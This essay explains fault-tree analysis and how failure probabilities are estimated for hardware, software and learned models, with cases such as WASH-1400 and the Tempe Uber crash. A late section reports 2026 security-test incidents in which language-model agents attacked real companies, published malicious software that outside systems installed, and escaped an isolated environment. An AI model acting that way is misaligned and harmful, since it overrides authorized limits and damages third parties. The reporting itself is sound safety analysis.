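A basic event either occurs or doesn't, but a real part can fail in several ways, with different effects on the system. In the example of the two amplifiers, Vesely and colleagues assume that 90% of an amplifier's failures are open circuits, which are harmless while the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables the whole system. As a precaution, they treat the remaining 5% like short circuits. The probability that a single failure disables the system is then 0.0002, which is 200 times the one in a million calculated by treating each amplifier as simply working or failed. The remedy in this case is to give each failure mode its own basic event.

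Partial failures are harder to model because a valve, for example, can open by any amount. Some extensions of fault trees give a part several states. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a pump can be normal, slow or stopped, and cooling fails if either pump stops or both are slow. Each slow pump also doubles the rate at which the other fails. The analyst still has to choose the boundary between normal and slow, and needs failure data for each state.

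### Probabilities that belong together

Each basic event needs a probability that applies to the conditions in the tree. A pump's record in monthly tests may be a poor predictor of whether it will run in a hot, flooded room during an accident. Vesely and colleagues separate primary failures, which happen under conditions the part was designed for, from secondary failures, which happen outside those conditions. A probability estimated from primary failures is of little use for estimating the probability of secondary ones.

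A component's failure probability also depends on time. The valves in Jahanian's shutdown system each develop 1.5 hidden faults per million hours, and technicians test them once a year. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so each valve is out of action about 0.66% of the time. This calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, which is a Weibull curve with k = 1. For a valve that wears, the engineer would need to know its age and average 1 - S(t) over the time between tests.

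Multiplying the two valves' averages gives 0.000043, which makes up most of his result. However, if technicians test both valves on the same day, each valve is most likely to be broken just before the next test. Averaging the product over the year then gives about 0.000057, a third higher. The product of the averages is therefore too low even if the valves fail independently at every moment.

Often nobody knows the probabilities of the basic events well. Uncertainty propagation replaces each probability with a range or distribution and calculates the resulting spread in the top event's probability. One method draws random values many times and evaluates the tree for each draw. Another uses fuzzy numbers, which let an expert describe a probability as "low" or "medium" without choosing a sharp boundary.

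These methods can also go wrong if the analyst treats related uncertainties as separate. Suppose the pumps in the reactor example are the same model, so they share a failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.003 or 0.03. The probability that both fail is then either 0.000009 or 0.0009, which averages 0.00045. An analyst who draws a separate value for each pump will instead get 0.00027, the square of the average failure probability of 0.0165, however many simulations they run.

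### Order and timing

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a system with a main unit, a backup, and a switch that activates the backup. If the switch breaks first, the system goes down when the main unit fails, but if the switch breaks after activating the backup, the system keeps running. An AND gate counts both sequences as system failures. When the switch and the main unit have the same constant hazard rate, half of the cases where both fail occur in the harmless order, so the gate gives twice the true probability.

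Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. The output of a priority AND gate occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. A spare gate represents a part with one or more replacements, and lets an unused spare, such as a tyre in the boot, fail at a lower rate than one in service.

Accounting for the order of failures makes the calculation harder. A common method converts the tree into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random. Each state represents which parts have failed and in what order. For a tree with three basic events, Ruijters and Stoelinga need 16 states. A tree with ten events would need almost 10 million if every order were recorded. Software reduces the number by solving independent branches separately and merging states whose differences don't affect the result.

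In 1981 Vesely and colleagues thought that analysts seldom needed to model the order of events. Ruijters and Stoelinga consider spare parts and dependent events common enough to require more than the standard tree. Ignoring order in an AND gate can only overstate the risk, so a standard tree may be good enough for checking a system against a risk limit. It is less suitable for comparing two backup designs that differ mainly in their order of events.

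### When a working part makes things worse

Standard fault trees are also coherent, meaning that an additional failure never makes the system safer. The usual upper bounds on the top event's probability depend on this property.

Jahanian gives a counterexample. Gas leaks from a pipe, and an isolation valve should close. If the valve stays open, gas accumulates, and a spark would make it explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve has to open. If the relief valve sticks, the pipe bursts next to a permanent flame. An explosion can therefore happen in two ways, one of which requires the isolation valve to work.

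He assigns a probability of 0.05 to the leak, the spark and the failure of each valve. The probability of an explosion is then 0.0025, and 95% of it comes from the route on which the isolation valve works. Improving the isolation valve has no effect with these numbers, because a spark is as likely as a stuck relief valve. If the probability of a spark were 0.01, an explosion would be five times as likely with a perfect isolation valve (0.0025) as with one that never closed (0.0005).

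Analysts can represent this with a NOT gate, and some software handles such trees exactly. Other programs assume the valve is certain to work and drop that event from the cut set. This changes the total only slightly here, but it hides that this route to the accident requires the valve to work. The analyst needs to know how the software handles a NOT gate.

### A reactor estimate and what happened next

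Analysts mostly draw fault trees for rare accidents, so they can seldom check the estimates against experience. The nuclear industry provides one case where they can. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows an initial fault as each safety system works or fails. It estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

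In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US power reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. If the estimate had been correct, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would have been no more than 2.5%. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance would have been up to about 40%. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but this one is evidence that the estimate was too low.

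The study's account of how accidents happen proved more accurate. It had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling.

A review group appointed by the NRC had already drawn a similar distinction in 1978. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. But it recommended that the NRC use fault trees and event trees more widely, and Vesely and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their manual.

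According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave a probability of mission success so low that it discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis. NASA relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An implausible number can be a good reason to look for a mistake in the model, but by abandoning the calculations NASA gave up a way to compare risks.

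### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others raise the more basic objection that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified. The fault may lie in the specification, the timing, or what one part's designer assumed about another. A fault tree of such an accident has no broken part to use as a basic event, and making every part more reliable would not prevent the accident.

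Vesely and colleagues distinguish faults from failures. In one of their examples, a drawbridge opens without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge worked properly, so they call the event a fault. Another of their examples comes from an early battle of the American Civil War. A general sent an officer an order and then two amended versions, each with a different messenger. All three messengers arrived, but out of sequence, and this affected the battle. When a part works properly but at the wrong time or place, they call it a command fault and trace it back to whatever gave the command.

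A tree can therefore include accidents in which nothing breaks, but they are hard to add because an analyst has to think of the interaction that causes one and then find its probability. Manufacturers keep records of how often relays stick, but nobody has comparable records of how often three messages arrive in the wrong order. Some interactions also depend on continuous adjustment, such as an operator and an automatic controller each reacting to what the other has just done. A tree of separate events represents this poorly, even with gates that specify the order of events.

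Defenders of fault trees reply that a tree can be worth drawing even if nobody trusts the final probability, because it sets out an argument systematically and reviewers can inspect its gaps. Each gate is a claim that the causes below it, alone or together, are enough to produce the event above. A reviewer can ask whether the list of causes is complete, or why two events under an AND gate should be independent. Vesely and colleagues describe the tree as a qualitative model that analysts may also evaluate numerically.

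This is a good reason to draw the tree, but a weaker reason to trust the probability calculated from it. A reviewer who knows drawbridges will notice that the attendant is missing, but one with the same training as the analyst may overlook the same interaction, and the probability will look no less precise. In Leveson's alternative, the analyst therefore starts from the system's control structure and works out which commands would be unsafe, and when, before looking for broken parts.

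## Can a trained model have a failure probability at all?

A fault tree for a car may include the basic event "the detector misses a stop sign", and every basic event needs a probability. A pump's failure probability reflects differences between pumps and the wear on each one, but copies of a sign detector are identical and don't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) raised the same difficulty for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, since in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect and has no reliability to measure.

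### Random inputs to a fixed model

Butler and Finelli's answer, which is the usual one in software reliability, is that the randomness comes from the inputs. A program receives a sequence of inputs that nobody can predict, and it fails when it meets one that it handles wrongly. The probability of failure on demand is the chance of this on a single input drawn from the operational profile. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines it for trained models as

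p = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × w(x),

where P(x) is the probability of x in the operational profile, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

Suppose a detector meets only four scenes: a clear sign by day (90% of the time), a clear sign at night (8%), a sign half covered by snow (1.5%) and a sign with tape over a numeral (0.5%). It always reads the first two correctly and always misreads the others, so its failure probability p is 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02. The only randomness is in which scene the detector meets. In a town where snow half covers 10% of the signs, the same detector would have a p above 0.1, so p depends on both the detector and its profile.

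Machine-learning researchers study almost the same quantity, which they call generalisation error. It is a model's expected error on inputs it did not see in training. If those inputs follow the operational profile and every wrong answer counts as a failure, the generalisation error equals p. According to Pai, nobody can calculate it exactly, although learning theory can put a probabilistic bound on it.

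Developers estimate generalisation error from the share of wrong answers on held-out test data. This share can be a poor estimate of the failure probability to use in a fault tree. Developers often collect equal numbers of each type of sign, although stop signs and parking signs are not equally common on the road. Many errors are also harmless. If the top event is a collision at a junction, the analyst should include only the inputs on which the detector makes a dangerous mistake.

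A fault tree may also need a failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli show how to convert one into the other. If a program receives m inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p, independently of the rest, it survives for t hours with probability

S(t) = (1 - p)^(mt), or approximately exp(-mpt).

This is a Weibull curve with shape k = 1 and scale s = 1/(mp). For a detector that processes ten images a second and fails on one in a million, s is about 28 hours, so even a detector this accurate would make a mistake roughly once per day of continuous driving.

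The conversion exaggerates the number of separate incidents, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and a detector that misreads a sign in one will probably misread it in the next. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider the IID assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions of this kind. Counting one demand per sign instead of one per image removes much of the problem, but not all, because neighbouring signs are seen in the same weather and light.

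### Sampled answers and the missing age

A language model adds a second source of randomness. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Even with this sampling switched off, small rounding differences can change the output when a server processes requests in batches of different sizes. The formula for p still works if w(x) becomes the probability that the model gets x wrong, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

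However, p alone no longer describes how the model fails. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Both have a p of 0.01. If a perfect checker catches each wrong answer and the model then tries once more, model B fails twice on only 0.01% of prompts, but model A still fails on 1%. A fault tree that multiplied 0.01 by 0.01 for the two attempts would be right for B and wrong by a factor of 100 for A. Real models fall between the two, and developers can measure where by running each test prompt several times.

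Even with sampling, a model with fixed parameters and a stable operational profile has the same chance of failure on every demand, however many it has already handled. The Weibull shape k is therefore 1 by construction and has not been measured. Hong and colleagues prefer the number of calls as the time scale for algorithms, but this measures only exposure. For the starter motor in the earlier example, the number of starts measured both exposure and wear.

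If an engineer fits a Weibull curve to a fixed model's failures and gets a k other than 1, the cause must be something other than ageing, such as a change in the inputs or a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A single run of an agent is a special case because it has a beginning and a length, and early mistakes can remain in the agent's working text.

### Why aviation leaves software out of the sum

Many engineers accept this definition of p and still refuse to put such a number in a safety calculation. Aviation is the clearest example. Regulators limit the average probability of each dangerous condition, with lower limits for worse effects. For a "minor" condition, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour. Engineers following the industry's safety assessment guideline, ARP4761A, use fault trees to divide each limit among the parts of the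 aircraft. According to Pai, in conventional systems they have done this only for hardware.

For software, they rely on the rigour of development. The worse the effects of a failure could be, the more demanding the process for finding and correcting errors. Pai reports that the guidance deliberately avoids the concept of a software failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reprints the explanation in DO-178C, the main guidance document, that methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". That passage is about predictions from development records, such as the structure of the code and the rate at which reviewers find defects, so it is not in itself an argument against testing a program on its operational profile.

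A tree built this way gives the probability of an accident caused by hardware, assuming the software does what it should. That assumption may be reasonable when reviewers can trace each line of code to a requirement. Leaving out a learned component would amount to giving it a failure probability of zero, which is harder to defend because nobody can read the component's rule and its errors may be the most likely cause of the accident.

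Pai expects aviation authorities to require numerical targets for learned components as well as a rigorous process. Publications meant to inform future rules have proposed linking the limits on dangerous conditions to measures of a model's performance, but the available guidance does not explain which measures to use or how to derive a model's requirements from such a limit. Pai works through an example of this derivation for an aircraft braking system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) took on writing an industry standard. In 2025, Pai described the industry's guidelines as still in preparation.

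According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 was still the baseline in the car industry in August 2026. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous development must be. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software.

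A detector that misreads an unfamiliar scene is running as its developers built it, so it has not malfunctioned in this sense. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that are inadequate for the situations they are used in. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, is more favourable to statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at the highest of its four safety levels. But the standard also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

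### How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the operational profile and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true probability of failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 - p)^n. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after 3,000 inputs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about one in a thousand. Here, 95% confidence means that a model with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% probability that this model's p is within the bound.

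The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years, if the copies received independent inputs and nobody changed the software during the test.

Butler and Finelli get similar figures by a different method. They take a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

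They also examine whether a record of improvement could replace some of this testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, then extrapolate it. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug needed to reach the target ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

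The exception is a system that receives few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a program acts only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for the real-time systems they had in mind, but it might help with some learned components. Developers can run a model on stored images in parallel, much faster than a car would encounter them. They would still need millions of independent scenes drawn from the real operational profile, and the correct answer for each. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

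Sometimes nobody can observe whether a model's answer was right. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that decides whether a driverless car's planned movement is safe. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, an engineer cannot tell from the log whether braking was necessary. The engineer has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation, and the failure count depends on how good the simulation is.

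*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's: the dependability required of critical software is often impossible to achieve and even more often impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that evidence can support as "relatively modest". These arguments limit how small a failure probability testers can establish for software, but they don't rule one out. Testers can readily establish that software meets a requirement of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands.

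### Counting miles

Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because developers have counted both the miles and the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of 3/n, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

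| Question, with 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most the human rate, if no failure occurs? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Is the rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower? | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety through test driving alone before releasing them.

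Ten years later, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has roughly covered the smaller distance. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and has also reported driving more than four million miles a week. According to the company, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence about injuries, but some serious crashes did occur, so it doesn't meet the failure-free condition in the first row of the table. At four million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

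The result also applies only to a particular operational profile. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, while the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads. Most importantly, the miles came from cars already in service. Kalra (2016) expected this in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, where she calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks and called widespread deployment "the true test". A company can therefore gather such evidence, but mostly after it has made the deployment decision that the evidence was supposed to inform.

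### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian methods take into account what an assessor knows about a system before the test, which the 3/n rule ignores. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. When the test contains no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete prior. Choosing a standard distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has defended.

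Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, not a full prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes one claim about a system without being certain of it. Among all the priors consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

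Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. The developer's goal, g, is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets it. The bound to demonstrate, b, is the human fatality rate. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 - θ just above the bound, because a car that is barely unacceptable is the hardest kind to detect. With no fatalities, reaching 95% confidence takes about

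n = ln(19(1 - θ)/θ) / (b - g) miles,

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05.

An assessor with a θ of 0.9 needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one with a θ of 0.1 needs 476 million. The reduction in the first case comes almost entirely from the initial belief. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no miles, and one who starts at 90% only needs the test to raise that confidence to 95%.

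The assessor therefore has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that can stop the car and contains no learned parts, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Such evidence is much harder to find for a learned component with no backup. However many miles the car drives, the method at least never supports a claim that the car is better than the original goal, because the assessor gave no reason to expect that.

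By the same method, a single fatality raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With 43 fatalities and a bound 20% below the human rate, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles, while the method of Zhao and colleagues requires 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as being in the interest of public safety, but part of it comes from an implausible worst case. The least favourable prior places all of the assessor's optimism at the lowest rate the example allows, one fatality in 10^15 miles, and at that rate 43 fatalities would be almost impossible. An assessor who could rule out such extreme rates would need far fewer miles.

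A software update also requires more driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This odd result arises because the assessor had a direct belief about the old version's safety, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it.

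The method is practical for less demanding requirements. For example, an assessor may be 90% sure that a farm vehicle in a closed field meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are then enough to claim a rate of one in 1,000. The 3/n rule requires about 3,000 miles for the same claim.

Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, is not the least favourable for another, such as confidence in a bound, so an assessment that is cautious about the first can be optimistic about the second. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore derives separate worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in the future. Incomplete data can cause a similar problem. Many logs record that a monitor failed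 but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, and Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Adding up the errors cell by cell

Conservative Bayesian inference treats the learned component as a closed box. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead estimate p from the component's behaviour in each region of its input space. One reason is that an image classifier may label a test image correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice, so one correct answer is weak evidence about nearly identical images.

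The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, by smoothing the available data into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell, run the model on them, and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error by its frequency of use, and add up the results.

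The last step is to apply the formula for p to cells instead of single inputs. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on an artificial problem in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They make the cells 0.004 wide because the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. If all the data points in a cell have the same label, that label counts as the correct one. If their labels differ, Dong and colleagues assume the model is always wrong there. The empty cells are the most difficult, and for these they take a vote among the model's own predictions.

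| Data set | Error on test data | Average error per cell | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the estimated p is higher than the average error per cell because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs fall. Dong and colleagues regard this estimate as more informative than the test error. But their method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, and in that case the test error is also an estimate of p. The test error is nearly four times as high as their estimate in the main example, and almost ten times as high with sparse data.

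The vote in the empty cells may explain part of this gap. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote yields the wrong label and the method records no errors there. The two estimates are closest for the dense data, which would fit this explanation. The method's margin of error does not reflect this problem, because it covers sampling error but not the possibility that an assumption is false. For the main example, the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, against an estimate of 0.4891%.

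Photographs have too many dimensions for every cell to be tested. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a short list of numbers (8 or 16 in their two experiments on standard image collections), estimate the frequencies there, and test a random sample of cells around real images. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot and to a small ground vehicle that recognizes traffic signs. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, reduced the estimated p for the underwater robot. For the ground vehicle, it lowered average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall.

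Dong and colleagues are open about the assumptions behind these numbers, several of which they consider hard to justify:

- The available data represent the operational profile. Developers often collect balanced data instead, or do not yet know how people will use the model.
- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate it. New data can reveal a smaller distance, and the analyst then has to redraw the cells.
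- The model does better than random guessing in every cell. They call this a strong assumption if there are regions where the model performs very badly.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow some other pattern.
- The estimates for all the cells are independent. They make this assumption largely to keep the mathematics manageable.
- For images, the choice of which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty, so errors in the estimated frequencies and error rates are small enough to ignore.

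They doubt that any equally rigorous method for learned components can use weaker assumptions than theirs. An engineer can check some of their assumptions during operation, for example by comparing new inputs with the estimated profile.

Dong and colleagues intend the result to be used in fault trees. In the underwater example, the top event is that the robot comes too close to an oil pipeline or another object it is inspecting. One basic event that can lead to this is the classifier mislabeling the object, which causes the robot to plan a bad route. The analyst starts from a tolerable probability for the top event, works down the tree to find how often the classifier may be wrong, and compares that limit with the estimated p. If p is too high, the developers retrain the model and assess it again. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on the record of human divers and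 remote operators, but little data on that record exists.

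## Are the failure modes known and the mechanisms understood?

An analyst who leaves an event out of a fault tree is in effect treating it as impossible. For example, the analyst may include "the detector misses the sign" but not "the detector reads the sign correctly, but too late". Weibull analysis also depends on prior knowledge, because an engineer who extends a curve beyond its data relies on knowing what makes the part fail.

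### A crack and an unfamiliar scene

Metal fatigue supports this kind of extrapolation. A crack starts at a flaw and grows slightly with each cycle of loading, until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. For much of that time, the growth per cycle is roughly proportional to a power of the range of stress at the crack's tip. In many steels the power is about 3, so doubling the load makes a crack of a given length grow about eight times as fast. An engineer can therefore test brackets at a high load, wait weeks instead of years for them to break, and convert the results to normal use. Inspectors can also measure the crack in service, and engineers know some of the conditions, such as corrosion, in which the formula stops working.

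No comparable formula exists for a sign detector processing an image of a sign half covered in snow. The detector applies the same multiplications and additions to this image as to any other, then outputs a label. Engineers know this arithmetic completely, but they have no measurable quantity that corresponds to the length of the crack. They know that errors become more common on scenes unlike the training data, but they can't calculate from this how many more errors twice as much snow would cause.

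Testers can estimate the detector's failure probability on its operational profile without understanding any failure mechanism, but they need that understanding to apply the estimate to conditions outside the sample.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

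| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
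| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. As a result, a woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds appeared to be standing still. The prediction worked only if an object's type stayed the same long enough for the software to track its movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its type changed.

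The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their speed to predict a crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so Fortune's (2019) report that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers" is slightly too strong.

The NTSB's figures for speed, distance and braking limits imply that the car could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 160 feet away and needed about 140 feet to stop. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that time. The operator had been looking down towards a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

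The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so this was largely the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which parts interact badly without breaking. A fault tree drawn beforehand for "the car hits a pedestrian" would almost certainly have included undetected pedestrians, failed brakes and an inattentive operator. Jaywalking is common enough that a reviewer could have added it. The tree would also have shown how much depended on the operator, since Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

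But few analysts would have listed the possibility that the software would erase an object's history each time it changed the object's label. A broad event such as "the software mispredicts a pedestrian's path" would have covered it. To estimate that event's probability, analysts would have needed data on how the software handled people walking bicycles across dark roads, and collecting that data would probably have revealed the problem.

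### Simulated targets that were real

In 2026, several AI developers reported that language-model agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found among 141,006 test runs. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

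In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and a model attacked the real company in four runs. In the second, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, a model could not reach its fictional target and broke into an unrelated company's system instead. It stopped after concluding that the system was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued.

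OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had compromised a real target during such tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

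A fault tree drawn beforehand for "a model under test gains access to an outsider's system" would have needed an AND gate with two inputs, "the model can reach the outside system" and "the model attacks it".

- A network left open by mistake is an obvious basic event for the first input. So is a fictional name that belongs to somebody real, since Irregular normally checked for this and missed one little-known domain.
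- The unrelated company would have fitted under a broad event such as "the model chooses a target outside the exercise".
- The public repository is harder. An analyst would have had to imagine that strangers' systems would install the software automatically, or else include a general branch for harm through public services.

The second input was the least understood. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models and does not regard the incidents as new kinds of failure. Yet its pre-release tests "did not anticipate them", because nobody had tried an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its limits. The probability of this known failure mode under those conditions was therefore unknown. Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, with an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action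 in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third.

Multiplying the probabilities of the two inputs would also have been wrong, because the inputs shared a cause. The testers mistakenly believed that the network was closed, so they left the connection open and put a false statement in the prompt, which made the model more likely to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A fault tree that listed only a misconfigured network under its first input would have missed other ways to reach the same top event. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and OpenAI reports that agents went beyond the authorized range there too. In another case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. An analyst can include "the model finds an unknown vulnerability" as an event, but has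 no record from which to estimate its probability.

### Estimating how much is missing

Nobody can count the events missing from a tree. A record of failures can, however, provide an estimate of how often the next failure will be of a kind that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea attributed to Alan Turing. If a record contains n failures, and f₁ kinds of failure occur exactly once in it, then

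probability that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

If 40 of 200 recorded failures are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 40/200, or 20%. This is because, for a failure picked at random from the record, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it is of a new kind should be about the same.

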